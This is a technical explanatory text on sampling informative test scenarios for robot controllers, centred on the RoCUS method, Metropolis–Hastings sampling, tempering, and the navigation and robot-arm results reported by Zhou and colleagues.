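The first formula uses the mean and standard deviation of *b* over ordinary runs and removes its units, so the choice of units again makes no difference. The second is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A run with the mean value of *b* has *β* = 0.5. RoCUS then applies the relaxation to *β* with a target of 1, and chooses *σ* so that a share *α* of ordinary runs has *β* between 1 − √3*σ* and 1. The window lies only below the target because *β* cannot exceed 1. To look for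 low values of *b*, the tester negates *b*.

The self-driving car from the first section shows what this does. Suppose it meets three situations, with the invented probabilities and swerves below. The mean swerve is 0.18 metres and the standard deviation is 0.27. With *σ* = 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

| Situation | Prior | Swerve | *b*₀ | *β* | Score | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
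| Ordinary driving | 0.909 | 0.1 m | −0.31 | 0.42 | 0.00000006 | Under 0.001% |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.09 | 1 m | 2.99 | 0.952 | 0.89 | 98.8% |
| Farm animal | 0.001 | 3 m | 10.33 | 0.99997 | 1.00 | 1.2% |

Maximal mode returns almost only pedestrians, whereas a search for the worst case would return the farm animal, which causes a swerve three times as large. This is because the sigmoid flattens out. A swerve three standard deviations above the mean already has a *β* of 0.95, and no larger swerve can score much higher. The choice between the two then depends on the prior, under which pedestrians are 90 times as common. The name "maximal" is therefore slightly misleading, because the mode finds runs that are clearly high by the controller's usual standards and, among those, returns the likely ones more often.

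How far it does so depends on *α*. In this example, *σ* = 0.1 corresponds to an *α* of 9.1%, the combined share of pedestrians and farm animals. If the tester lowers *α* to 0.1%, the window includes only the farm animal, and with *σ* = 0.01 the farm animal makes up 99.9% of the sample. The same formula can therefore also approximate a worst-case search.

Because the example has only three possible swerves, any *σ* from about 0.03 to 0.33 gives the same *α* of 9.1%. At the top of that range, ordinary driving would make up 69% of the sample because it is so common. Real behaviour values usually vary continuously, so *α* determines *σ*, but low-scoring tasks can still make up much of the sample if they are very common.

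### Failure as a yes-or-no condition

If the tester can say exactly what counts as a failure, the score can again be 1 or 0. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) defines its target this way. In one of its tests, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The random quantities are the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. A run fails if the two collide, and every safe run has a likelihood of zero. The failure distribution is therefore the distribution of ordinary runs restricted to those that end in a collision.

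This distribution usually conditions on an event with positive probability, because failure covers a range of outcomes, whereas the exact posterior for a one-hour commute conditions on a single value. It also keeps the true proportions of different failures. If a swerve of half a metre or more counts as a failure, pedestrians account for 98.9% of failures and farm animals for 1.1%, the same shares the car would produce on the road. The relaxed posterior comes very close to these shares here, but it is not guaranteed to.

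The drawback is that the result depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of two metres, only the farm animal remains. A collision at walking pace scores the same as one at full speed, and a miss by a centimetre scores no more than an uneventful drive. A sampler therefore gets no guidance until it finds a failure by chance, so Delecki and colleagues smooth the condition before sampling.

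Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *PosteriorBench* how much computation that lack of guidance can require. They define the same kind of yes-or-no posterior for a small language model, over responses that contain, for example, a profane word. To obtain exact samples, they generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts and kept the ones that showed the behaviour. The rarest behaviours they include appear about once in 100,000 responses. They then tested quicker methods, but none combined low computation with a close match to the exact samples. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little computation, but the responses stayed far from the true distribution. Training the model on real examples of the behaviour came closer, but first required finding those examples.

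Xun and colleagues gave the methods only yes-or-no labels because they consider most language model behaviours binary. For example, an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. Robot behaviours are more often a matter of degree. Even a run without a collision has a minimum distance to the pedestrian, and a tester who has that measurement would be unwise to discard it.

### Prior times the exponential of cost

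Dawson and Fan keep the degree of failure but use no *σ* or *α*. Their tester supplies a cost, *J*, which is higher the worse the run goes. They add the logarithm of the prior to get what they call the risk-adjusted cost, and sample tasks in proportion to its exponential. For a fixed controller design this is the same as

prior × exp(*J*)

They call it a pseudo-posterior because the second factor is not the probability of any observation. Each extra unit of cost makes up for a prior that is *e* (about 2.7) times smaller, so the choice of unit matters a great deal. If the cost is the swerve in metres, the farm animal's extra two metres multiply its weight by 7.4 relative to the pedestrian's, far too little to offset its being 90 times rarer. If the tester multiplies the cost by ten, the same two metres multiply its weight by about 485 million.

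A later version of the method, described by Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, adds a threshold *J*\*, the cost at which a run counts as a failure:

prior × exp(−[*J*\* − *J*]₊)

The brackets stand for a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and squeezes negative ones towards −1. The score still rises exponentially with cost up to the threshold, then levels off at no more than 2.7 times its value there. The table compares the targets on the swerving example, with the threshold set at the pedestrian's one-metre swerve.

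| Target | Ordinary driving | Pedestrian | Farm animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior alone | 90.9% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Worst case | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximal mode, *σ* = 0.1 | Under 0.001% | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Swerve of at least 0.5 m | 0% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Prior × exp(cost), cost in metres | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| The same, cost × 10 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | Over 99.99% |
| With threshold, cost in metres | 80% | 19% | 0.5% |
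| With threshold, cost and threshold × 10 | 0.1% | 97% | 3% |

Without a threshold, raising the multiplier shifts the sample from mostly uneventful driving to only farm animals. Pedestrians never make up most of the sample. Their share peaks at about 31%, at a multiplier of roughly 2.1, because an exponential steep enough to suppress ordinary driving already favours the farm animal heavily. With the threshold, the larger multiplier produces the kind of sample the tester probably wanted, and the multiplier mainly controls how sharply the score drops below the threshold.

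A worst-case search doesn't have this issue, because the farm animal causes the largest swerve whatever unit we measure it in. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) makes the same point about statistical methods that use a loss function in place of a likelihood. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the best answer, but it does change how much weight the loss has relative to the prior. The data carry no direct information about the right constant, so the statistician has to set it some other way.

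In practice the constant may be hidden in the cost function. For their power-grid tests, Dawson and Fan add the cost of generating electricity to a penalty for breaking voltage and power limits, and multiply the size of each violation by 100. At full strength, a violation of 0.1 in the simulator's units therefore makes a scenario about 22,000 times more likely to be sampled. A designer might choose 100 just to make violations clearly worse than expensive electricity, without meaning to decide how rare a failure can be and still be worth looking at.

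The tester also has to choose *α* in RoCUS, but it is easier to choose sensibly than a multiplier. "About the top 5% of ordinary runs" means much the same for jerk as for path length, whereas the tester cannot interpret a multiplier of ten without knowing how widely the costs are spread.

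## Drawing samples with Metropolis–Hastings

Once the tester has defined the posterior, RoCUS samples from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC methods take a random walk through the possibilities, following rules that make the walk visit each region in proportion to its probability.

### One step of the walk

Without randomness in the controller or the simulator, the walk only has to move between tasks. Write *h*(*t*) for the score of the run on task *t* multiplied by the prior density π(*t*). The algorithm then works like this:

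1. Compute *σ* from *α*, using ordinary runs.
2. Pick a random starting task *t*.
3. Propose a nearby task *t*′. In the arena, this means nudging every obstacle point a little.
4. Run the controller on *t*′, measure the behaviour and compute *h*(*t*′).
5. Compute the acceptance ratio *a*, given below.
6. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is less than *a*, move to *t*′. Otherwise stay at *t*.
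7. Record the current task, whether or not it has changed, and go back to step 3.

The acceptance ratio is

*a* = [*h*(*t*′) × *q*(*t*|*t*′)] / [*h*(*t*) × *q*(*t*′|*t*)]

where *q*(*t*′|*t*) is the probability density of proposing *t*′ from *t*. If the two proposal densities are equal, they cancel and only *h* matters.

Suppose the tester wants nearly straight paths, so the target deviation is zero, and *σ* is 0.1. The robot's path through the current layout has a deviation of 0.20, which scores exp(−0.20²/0.02), or 0.135. In the proposed layout the deviation is 0.25, which scores 0.044. The uniform arena prior cancels, so *a* is 0.044/0.135, or 0.32, and the walk moves to this worse layout about a third of the time. If the proposed layout had a deviation of 0.15 instead, *a* would be 2.4 and the walk would certainly move there.

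To turn *h* into a probability density, the program would have to divide it by a normalising constant, the average score over all possible layouts. This average is an integral over 30 coordinates, but the program never needs to compute it because the constant cancels from the ratio of *h*(*t*′) to *h*(*t*).

Recording a task again after a rejection keeps the samples in the correct proportions. Suppose there are only two layouts, one three times as probable as the other, and the walk always proposes the one it is not at. It leaves the less probable layout after one step, but it accepts a move away from the more probable one only a third of the time, so it stays there for three steps on average. Counting every step gives the correct ratio of three to one, whereas counting only the moves would make the two layouts look equally common.

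### Proposals near the edge of the permitted range

Zhou and colleagues propose a new arena layout by drawing each obstacle coordinate from a bell curve centred on its current value, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Away from the edges, this moves each point by about 0.125 on average, nearly twice the radius of an obstacle made from a single point. The coordinates must stay between −0.7 and 0.7, so the program cuts off the bell curve at those limits and scales up what remains.

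Because of this scaling, the two proposal densities no longer cancel. Let *m*(*x*) be the share of the original bell curve around *x* that falls within the limits. It is almost 1 in the middle of the range, 0.84 at *x* = 0.6 and 0.5 at the edge, *x* = 0.7. For a move from *x* to *x*′, the program multiplies the acceptance ratio by *m*(*x*)/*m*(*x*′) for each of the 30 coordinates. Moving a coordinate from 0.6 to 0.7 multiplies the ratio by 1.68, and the reverse move divides it by 1.68.

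Without the correction, the walk would sample from the posterior multiplied by *m*. Obstacle points would appear at the edge of their square half as often as they should, and in the corners a quarter as often. *Treatment of boundaries in Markov chain Monte Carlo* demonstrates this error with ten million steps on a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, redrawing each proposal until it falls inside the range. The error is easy to overlook in a plot of the steps, which looks superficially better than the plot from a correct sampler, but the histogram is visibly wrong.

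*Jumping off the edge of the world* (2011), a post on a statistics blog, describes the simplest alternative, which is to propose from the full bell curve, treat anything outside the limits as having zero probability, and stay at the current point when a proposal lands there. This is also correct, but it would waste most of the steps in the arena. If the points are spread as they are under the prior, at least one of the 30 coordinates would leave its range in about 83% of proposals.

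For the arm, Zhou and colleagues use a proposal with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.035 in the three directions, cut off at the edges of the two target boxes. The gap between the boxes is 0.1 wide, so the walk can jump across it. About 9% of proposals from a target 0.1 to the left of centre land in the right-hand box, but hardly any do from 0.3 to the left.

Tiny steps explore slowly and large ones are mostly rejected, so the step size is a compromise. A well-known rule is to choose a size at which the walk accepts about 23.4% of its proposals. The theory behind the rule assumes very many dimensions, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the generalizability of the optimal 0.234 acceptance rate in random-walk Metropolis*, found that it also works fairly well in low dimensions. In two dimensions the best rate was sometimes higher, up to 39% for one distribution, but efficiency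 changed little over a broad range of rates.

### Burn-in, thinning and running costs

The first tasks in a run depend on where the walk started. A random starting layout probably doesn't show the chosen behaviour, and the walk may need many steps to reach layouts that do. Testers therefore discard an initial stretch, called the burn-in, and usually choose its length by judgement. Hobert and Jones, in *Honest Exploration of Intractable Probability Distributions via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, explain that choosing the length rigorously requires a detailed study of how the particular walk converges, so most users don't try.

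Zhou and colleagues collected 10,000 samples in each run and discarded the first 5,000. A run took one to three hours on a consumer-grade computer with one GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card, or roughly 0.4 to 1.1 seconds per sample. They consider this acceptable because RoCUS is for analysis before deployment and doesn't need to produce samples in real time.

The 5,000 remaining samples carry less information than 5,000 independent ones, because each layout is either a small change from the last one or an exact repeat. At an acceptance rate of 23.4%, they would contain only about 1,200 different layouts. If the random walk needs 20 steps to produce a nearly independent layout, they are equivalent to only about 250 independent samples. Plain rejection sampling, described in the previous section, gives independent samples. In the commuting example it needed about 28 runs for each sample it accepted,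 so 10,000 runs would yield about 360. The random walk therefore does better only if the behaviour is rarer than this or the walk mixes well, which means that it moves freely around the whole posterior and its layouts soon become nearly independent of earlier ones.

Thinning means keeping only samples at regular intervals, such as every tenth one. It saves storage and makes neighbouring samples less alike, but it adds no information. A tester might as well use every sample to compute averages, but thinning is useful for choosing 20 layouts to look at because it avoids near-duplicates.

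A tester with several processors can run several walks, or chains, at once. Zhou and colleagues call the method "embarrassingly parallel", with the repeated burn-in as the only extra computation, but this can be a large addition. Ten chains that each discard 5,000 samples and keep 500 yield as many samples as one chain that discards 5,000 and keeps 5,000. Each short chain takes 5,500 steps and the long one takes 10,000, so running the ten in parallel takes 55% as long but uses 5.5 times as much computation.

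Statisticians have disagreed about whether to use several chains. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, argues for one long run. Junker, Patz and Vanhoudnos describe MCMC as fundamentally a local search and recommend several well-separated starting points to help cover the whole space. Several chains seem better for robot testing, since a tester looking for unfamiliar behaviour has few other ways to notice that a chain is stuck.

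### Controllers that use random numbers

If the controller is random, RoCUS treats its random numbers, *u*, as part of what it samples. Many learned controllers, for example, choose an action by computing a mean and a standard deviation and adding the standard deviation times a random number to the mean. Once the task and all the random numbers are fixed, so is the trajectory. The posterior becomes

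score × p(*u*) × π(*t*)

where p(*u*) is the probability density of the random numbers. At each step the program nudges *t* and *u* together, includes the proposal densities for both in the acceptance ratio, and accepts or rejects them as a pair.

Sampling a controller's random numbers along with the scenario can add many dimensions. For a seven-joint arm, one random number per joint at each of 100 time steps adds 700 numbers to the three coordinates of the target. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by using only the mean action of their reinforcement-learning controller.

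The samples also become harder to interpret, because a large detour may come from an unlucky *u* rather than from the layout. The tester can check which by running the same layout again with fresh random numbers.

The tree planner needs a further step, because nobody knows in advance how many random numbers it will use. It first tries to go straight to the goal. If that fails, it picks a random point, tries to extend the nearest branch towards it and, if that works, tries to connect the point to the goal. It repeats this until it reaches the goal. It may need no random points in an easy layout and dozens in a cluttered one.

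Zhou and colleagues imagine an endless tape with all the random points written on it, including those for failed attempts. The planner always returns the same path for a given layout and tape. The program stores only the points the planner has read so far and adds a new one whenever the planner needs it. Suppose the planner needed 12 points for the current layout. For the next proposal, the program nudges the obstacles and each of the 12 stored points. If the planner now needs 15 points, the program draws the last three uniformly from the whole range, as the planner normally would.

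### Randomness in the world

The world can be random too, so an object may end up in a slightly different place each time the robot pushes it. A simulator produces this variation from random numbers, which the program can sample together with the task, as it does for a random controller. On a real robot, nobody can set or record the source of the variation. Zhou and colleagues list three options for this case but tested none of them.

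One way to handle random trajectories is to run each task once and treat the resulting trajectory as the only possible one. The samples still come from the intended posterior, as long as the program stores the behaviour value from the run it accepted and doesn't run the current task again at every step. The walk then moves between pairs of task and trajectory. Running a task in the real world samples a trajectory from p(*τ*|*t*). This factor appears in both the posterior and the proposal density, so it cancels in the acceptance ratio and the program never has to compute it. However, a single fluke run with a high score can keep the walk in place for a long time.

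Another option is to run each task several times and use the average behaviour, but the robot may never behave that way on any single run. If it passes an obstacle at 0.1 units on half its runs and at 0.9 on the other half, the average is 0.5, and a search for a clearance of 0.5 would return this task even though the robot never keeps that distance.

The last option is likelihood-free MCMC, a family of methods for models that can generate outcomes but cannot compute their probabilities. Approximate Bayesian computation, described in the previous section, relies on the same idea.

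All three are slow on hardware. At one minute per run, 10,000 steps would take about a week of continuous running, and averaging over ten runs per task would take about ten weeks. A simulator that needs a minute per run would be just as slow.

### Dimensions and jumps

A walk also needs more steps when a task has more coordinates. For smooth distributions with *d* independent coordinates, the best step size shrinks as 1/√*d*, and the number of steps needed to explore grows as *d*. Neal, Roberts and Yuen (2012), in *Optimal scaling of random walk Metropolis algorithms with discontinuous target densities*, studied distributions that drop abruptly to zero at the edges of a box, as the arena prior does. With ordinary, untruncated proposals, the step size for these distributions has to shrink as 1/*d*, and the number of steps grows as *d*². The best acceptance rate is also lower, at 13.5%. With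 ten times as many obstacle points, a walk would need about ten times as many steps in the smooth case and about a hundred times as many in the case with abrupt edges.

Neal and colleagues show that moving fewer coordinates at a time can be much faster for such distributions. A tester with a crowded arena could therefore try moving one or two obstacle points per step instead of all of them. Proposals that use the simulator's gradients can also help when there are many dimensions.

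The behaviour can also jump. Shifting one obstacle by a hundredth of a unit may close a gap and send the robot round the other side. The random walk remains valid, but where this happens often, nudging a good layout is hardly better than drawing a new one at random, because its neighbours may produce very different behaviour. According to Dawson and Fan, large jumps can also harm samplers that rely on gradients, which is partly why their method can run without gradients.

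### Layouts the walk never reaches

Zhou and colleagues checked mixing by plotting the behaviour value at each step. They did this for minimal straight-line deviation in the arena, with the hand-written formula and the tree planner, and for minimal gripper movement with the reinforcement-learning arm controller. They concluded that the walks mix quickly and that a few thousand samples are usually enough.

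These plots show whether the walk has reached tasks with the chosen behaviour, but they may not reveal that it has missed an entire group of such tasks, which statisticians call a mode. Suppose some layouts force a wide detour to the left and others an equally wide one to the right. A walk that visits only the left-hand group produces the same range of deviation values as one that visits both. Li and colleagues drew ten million samples from a one-dimensional distribution with three widely separated modes, and the walk never left the middle one. They point out that a walk can get stuck like this even with the recommended acceptance rate.

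It is safer to plot something that differs between the possible groups, such as which side of the diagonal the path takes, and to compare chains started from different points. When the imitation network's sampled paths mostly passed on one side, Zhou and colleagues restarted the sampler many times to rule out chance, and every restart showed the same pattern.

*MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions* (Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon, 2025) explains why walks get stuck. To leave a mode, a walk has to take many steps in a row towards less probable tasks. It may reject each of these steps, but it always accepts a step back up. If the probability halves with each step into the valley between two modes, a task ten steps down is about a thousand times less probable than the peak. If the bottom is twenty steps down, it is about a million times less probable, and a run of 10,000 steps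 would almost certainly not cross the valley.

In RoCUS, the depth of the valley depends on *σ*. In maximal mode with *σ* = 0.1, a layout with average behaviour scores about 0.000004, so a stretch of ordinary layouts between two groups of extreme ones is hard for the walk to cross. With *σ* = 0.3, the same layout scores 0.25 and the walk crosses easily. Lowering *α* to get more striking examples therefore also makes the walk more likely to miss some kinds of example altogether.

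### Restarts and tempering

Restarting from many random tasks gives the sampler several chances to find each mode, but it doesn't give the right proportions if each chain stays in the first mode it finds. For example, if one mode holds 90% of the posterior probability but half of the chains end up in the other, the combined sample will contain the two kinds of layout equally often.

A tester who knows something about the modes can design a proposal that jumps between them. For example, swapping the two coordinates of every obstacle point reflects an arena layout in the diagonal, so a walk that occasionally proposes the mirror image can cross from left to right in one step. The swap leaves the prior density unchanged and is its own reverse, so the acceptance ratio is the ratio of the two layouts' scores.

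Tempering is a more general method that samples from flatter versions of the posterior, in which the valleys are shallower. One way to flatten it is to raise the score to a power *λ* between 0 and 1 and leave the prior alone. At *λ* = 0 the walk samples ordinary tasks, and at *λ* = 1 it samples the full posterior. With the RoCUS score, raising to the power *λ* is the same as replacing *σ* with *σ*/√*λ*, so a *λ* of 1/9 turns a *σ* of 0.1 into 0.3.

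Dawson and Fan raise *λ* gradually over successive rounds of sampling, and run many chains from different starting points. They found that tempering was not always necessary. Parallel tempering instead runs chains at several values of *λ* at the same time and occasionally proposes that two neighbouring chains swap tasks. The probability of accepting a swap is

min{1, (score of the flatter chain's task / score of the sharper chain's task)^(difference in *λ*)}

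with both scores computed at the original *σ*. Suppose the chains have *λ* = 1 and *λ* = 1/9, and their current tasks score 0.88 and 0.135. They swap with a probability of about 19%. The flatter chain moves easily between modes, and swaps pass what it finds to the chain whose samples the tester keeps. A swap needs no new rollouts, because the program already has both scores, but five chains need five times as many rollouts as one.

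*From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (2026) notes that the performance of parallel tempering depends heavily on the choice of *λ* values. Chains rarely swap if the values are too far apart, but if there are too many values, a task needs many swaps to reach the chain that samples the posterior. Łatuszyński and colleagues report that spacing the values for a swap rate of about 23.4% works well, and that adaptive versions can find this spacing automatically.

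Parallel tempering can miss a narrow mode even when its ladder is well tuned. Suppose a robot gets confused only when the gap between two obstacles is almost exactly its own width. Flattening the posterior spreads probability over the many ordinary layouts, so the few with this gap lose most of their share. The flatter chains then almost never reach those layouts and can rarely pass them on. Łatuszyński and colleagues explain that when one mode narrows relative to another as dimensions are added, the time parallel tempering needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

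## What the samples showed about navigation and arm controllers

Zhou and colleagues ran this sampler on four types of controller. Two learn from data: an imitation-learning network, used only in the arena, and a reinforcement-learning network, used only on the arm. The other two, a dynamical system and a rapidly-exploring random tree, run in both settings, and their steering is not trained. The researchers set *α* to 10% and compared average behaviour over 500 runs from each posterior with that over 500 ordinary runs.

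### How the four controllers work

The imitation network copies paths that the tree planner found. Zhou and colleagues first smooth each path by moving every point to the midpoint of its two neighbours, unless that would cause a collision, and repeat this until the path stops changing. Like a string pulled tight, the finished path bends only where it touches an obstacle. When an obstacle lies straight ahead, some of the example paths go left and others go right. The network chooses among 100 separate headings because predicting the average heading would steer the robot into the obstacle.

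The reinforcement-learning network takes in 22 numbers, including the joint angles and the target's position, and outputs a small movement for each of the arm's seven joints.

The tree planner works on the arm much as it does in the arena, except that it searches the space of joint angles, where each point represents a complete pose of the arm. A separate program first finds a pose that puts the gripper on the target.

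The dynamical system is the hand-written formula from the first section. For each obstacle it computes a number called Γ, which is the robot's distance from a reference point inside the obstacle, divided by the distance from that point to the obstacle's surface in the same direction. Γ is 1 at the surface and grows as the robot moves away. The formula then splits the robot's velocity towards the goal into two parts and rescales them:

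- motion along the line from the reference point × (1 − 1/Γ)
- motion parallel to the surface × (1 + 1/Γ)

At the surface, the multipliers are 0 and 2, so the robot can only slide past. Far away, both are close to 1, so the robot heads almost straight for the goal.

### The straightest paths in the arena

Zhou and colleagues first looked for layouts in which the robot hardly strays from the diagonal between start and goal. The samples for the tree planner had a clear corridor along the diagonal, with obstacles on either side. This was the most predictable result, since the planner always tries a straight line first, and it is a useful sign that the sampler was working.

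The dynamical system's paths were also roughly symmetrical about the diagonal, but obstacles were slightly more common than usual at the two ends of the corridor, where they might seem to be in the way. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the tail effect, a quirk of the formula that makes the robot keep curving round an obstacle it has already passed.

The multipliers above show how this happens. Suppose the goal is far to the right, and the robot has just gone over the top of a round obstacle and is now to its upper right, at Γ = 2. Nothing stands between the robot and the goal, but the formula still halves the part of the robot's velocity that leads away from the obstacle and multiplies the part that runs round it by 1.5. The robot therefore turns about 27° downwards, in behind the obstacle, instead of heading right. If the obstacle sits on the diagonal, this turn brings the robot back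 towards that line, which would explain why obstacles at the ends of the corridor help to keep the path straight. Zhou and colleagues note that Khansari-Zadeh and Billard had already described this quirk for a related formula and had shown paths without it.

The imitation network's straightest paths mostly passed to the upper left of the diagonal, even though the sampled layouts had many obstacles there. The robot appeared to be steering towards them. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the smoothing step, which produced example paths that turn tightly round obstacles. This explanation fits the results from ordinary runs, where the network kept a mean distance of 0.262 from the nearest obstacle, about 15% less than the other two controllers.

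Zhou (2023), in *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models*, calls both the tail effect and the network's tight turns "obstacle-seeking" and warns that they may be undesirable on a robot that moves imprecisely. Gordon makes the same point about robots with inaccurate obstacle sensors. A simulator with perfect sensing and motion would not penalise either behaviour.

### Detours and distance from obstacles

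The table gives the mean behaviour value in ordinary runs, followed by the mean in the sampled runs.

| Behaviour sought | Dynamical system | Tree planner | Imitation network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low straight-line deviation | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.470 → 0.162 | 0.378 → 0.301 |
| Low jerk | 0.00184 → 0.00146 | 0.00042 → 0.00028 | 0.00070 → 0.00032 |
| Low legibility | 0.819 → 0.650 | 0.798 → 0.669 | 0.877 → 0.784 |
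| Low obstacle clearance | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.312 → 0.241 | 0.262 → 0.218 |
| High obstacle clearance | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.312 → 0.442 | 0.262 → 0.387 |

Every search moved the average in the intended direction, though by very different amounts.

The dynamical system's least legible runs were mostly the large detours mentioned in the first section. For any run that reaches the goal, legibility equals path efficiency, so a value of 0.650 means a path about 1.54 times as long as the straight line, and the ordinary average of 0.819 means one about 1.22 times as long. The imitation network's least legible runs averaged 0.784, only slightly worse than an ordinary run of either of the other controllers. However, about a tenth of its ordinary runs get stuck, and for those runs legibility doesn't measure the length of a completed path.

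Zhou and colleagues searched for both high and low obstacle clearance. The dynamical system passed closest to obstacles when they crowded around the start and the goal, and stayed furthest away when they clustered in the centre and it could swing wide to the left or right. Clearance roughly doubled in the search for high values but fell by only a quarter in the search for low ones. This difference may be partly because the low-clearance search had an unreachable target of zero, which would have made it less selective.

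The same problem may have affected a search for short paths, which also had a target of zero. Mean path length fell from 203 in ordinary runs to 166 in sampled runs for the dynamical system, and from 182 to 174 for the tree planner, but it stayed at 161 for the imitation network.

One of the clearance results looks like a sampling error. Zhou and colleagues found that clearance was highest for both the tree planner and the imitation network when obstacles clustered in the upper left corner. The network's result might reflect lopsided training, but the tree planner and the task prior are both symmetric about the diagonal, so layouts with the cluster in the lower right must be just as common in the planner's true posterior. The sampler's random walk probably crossed to that side rarely or never. Zhou and colleagues ruled this out for the network's straightest paths by restarting the sampler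 many times, but they mention no restarts for clearance. The network's preference for the upper left is therefore much better supported for straight paths than for clearance.

### The arm and its repair

The arm is fixed to the side of the table and starts above the tabletop. Its targets lie under the T-shaped divider, half on each side. The tree planner and the reinforcement-learning network usually succeeded, but the dynamical system usually failed.

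Zhou and colleagues looked for the targets that the tree planner and the network could reach with the least gripper movement. The tree planner's average gripper travel fell from 3.741 in ordinary runs to 1.192 in the samples. The sampled targets clustered heavily on the left. From the starting pose, the arm can reach some of the left-hand targets by moving in a straight line through joint-angle space, but every target on the right needs at least one intermediate pose. The arm's joints are not symmetrical, so the divider obstructs the arm more on the right.

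The reinforcement-learning network showed no such imbalance. Its average travel fell from 0.958 to 0.691, and the sampled targets lay on both sides. It had learned efficient movements for the right as well, without being given information about the asymmetry. However, its average jerk in ordinary runs was 0.00717, nearly four times the tree planner's, and even the samples chosen for smoothness averaged 0.00550. The dynamical system had by far the lowest jerk, but this may not reflect smoother control, because an arm stuck against a divider hardly moves.

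Zhou and colleagues also searched for illegible motion, which they define here as moving the gripper towards the wrong side of the divider. They found none from the reinforcement-learning network in 2,000 targets. If those were independent random targets, the true rate is probably below about 0.15%. The tree planner moved illegibly for targets almost anywhere on the right, and on the left mainly for those far back. This is limited evidence about tree planners in general, because users often smooth a planner's paths afterwards, and Zhou and colleagues deliberately tested the original version without smoothing.

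The dynamical system gave the most practical result. Its formula steers only the tip of the gripper, and a separate program works out joint angles that put the tip in the position the formula gives. To allow for the size of the robot's hand, which is 20.7 cm long, Zhou and colleagues extended the edges of the divider's horizontal part by 10 cm in the formula's map of the obstacles. The controller always succeeded when the gripper moved on its own, but it succeeded in fewer than 15% of runs with the whole arm attached.

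They then used RoCUS to sample targets for which the gripper finished as close as possible to its goal. All the successful runs were on the left. They concluded that the forearm or elbow was catching on the edge of the divider while the gripper stayed clear, and that the arm's shape made this more likely on the right. A wider margin would keep the gripper and the rest of the arm further from the edge, so they raised it from 10 cm to 20 cm and sampled again. This time the targets were fairly evenly balanced between the two sides.

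Zhou and colleagues report that the success rate improved drastically, but they give no figure. The restored balance between left and right doesn't show how often the modified controller succeeds, because samples of its best runs would be evenly split even if it succeeded on only 5% of targets on each side. The first set of samples doesn't show the success rate either. The original controller succeeded less than 15% of the time overall, and only on the left. Half of all targets are on the left, so it succeeded on less than 30% of those, but someone who looked only at the samples might conclude that it worked well there.

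This diagnosis may also not have needed posterior sampling. With a success rate of 10%, 200 ordinary runs would include about 20 successes. If the two sides were equally easy, the chance that all 20 would fall on the left is about one in a million, so a plot of the successful targets would have revealed the problem. The arena is harder, because a layout has 30 coordinates and an ordinary run rarely shows the behaviour strongly.

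### From a pattern to its cause

The samples showed where the arm succeeded, but the idea that its elbow was catching came from people who knew how the controller worked. The other explanations also came from people with such knowledge, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

The tree planner's preference for left-hand targets is easy to verify, since the planner first tests the straight line. The repair provides some evidence for the explanation of the dynamical system's failures, because a change based on that explanation had the predicted effect. But a wider margin changes the gripper's whole route, so the improvement doesn't prove that the elbow caused the failures. The simulator could settle this by recording which part of the arm touches the divider in each failed run.

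The tail effect follows from the formula, but it is less certain that it explains the extra obstacles at the ends of the corridor, particularly as the excess was slight. Zhou and colleagues point out that the formula can be modified to remove the effect, but they don't report sampling from a modified version. They also propose a behaviour function that measures the difference between two controllers' trajectories on the same task. They suggest using it to check software updates, for example to find road conditions in which a car's new controller swerves more than the old one. A tester could use it here to find the layouts in which removing the tail effect changes the path most.

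The explanation for the imitation network's preference for the left is the weakest. Zhou and colleagues reason that the network's structure treats both directions alike, so the imbalance must come from chance in the example paths or in training. This is plausible, but they don't establish which of the two it is. Training several networks on the same examples from different random starting points would help to settle this. If some favoured the left and others the right, the cause would be chance in training. If all favoured the left, the cause would more likely be the examples. Adding a mirror image of every example path would also test this.

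The samples also contain only unusually straight runs, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary ones. The network might go left and right equally often in general but swing wider when it goes right. A tester could check this by counting how often it goes each way in ordinary runs.

Most of the searches were for good behaviour, such as straight paths, smooth motion or a gripper that finishes near its target. Zhou and colleagues give highly jerky motion as an example of what a tester might use RoCUS to find, but they report jerk results only from searches for low jerk. Searching for good behaviour made sense for the dynamical system on the arm, which failed so often that its rare successes were more informative. For a controller that usually works, a tester will more often want to see the bad runs, and the evidence on those comes mainly from the searches for low legibility and low clearance.

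### Whether people learn from sampled examples

Neither the RoCUS paper nor Zhou's thesis, which retells the experiments, tests whether the samples help people understand a robot more accurately. Booth (2024), another member of the team, concludes in the thesis *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* that seeing such examples helps people form a conceptual model of a system and debug it. For RoCUS, the evidence is what its developers learned from using it, and they already knew the controllers well.

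In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) tested another kind of selected example on people with less expertise. They showed them a policy's critical states, which are situations where the choice of action matters a great deal. One way to find these is to look for states where the best action has a much higher expected reward than the average action. The examples come from a ranking by importance rather than a posterior over tasks, but the aim is similar.

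The first study used the video game Pong and 72 online participants, divided among six conditions. In one condition, participants learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. In the others, they saw a set of critical states that was either correct or contained a single flaw. The flaw could be a wrong action, a missing critical state or a state that didn't really matter. Participants then said whether they would take control from the policy in each of six game situations.

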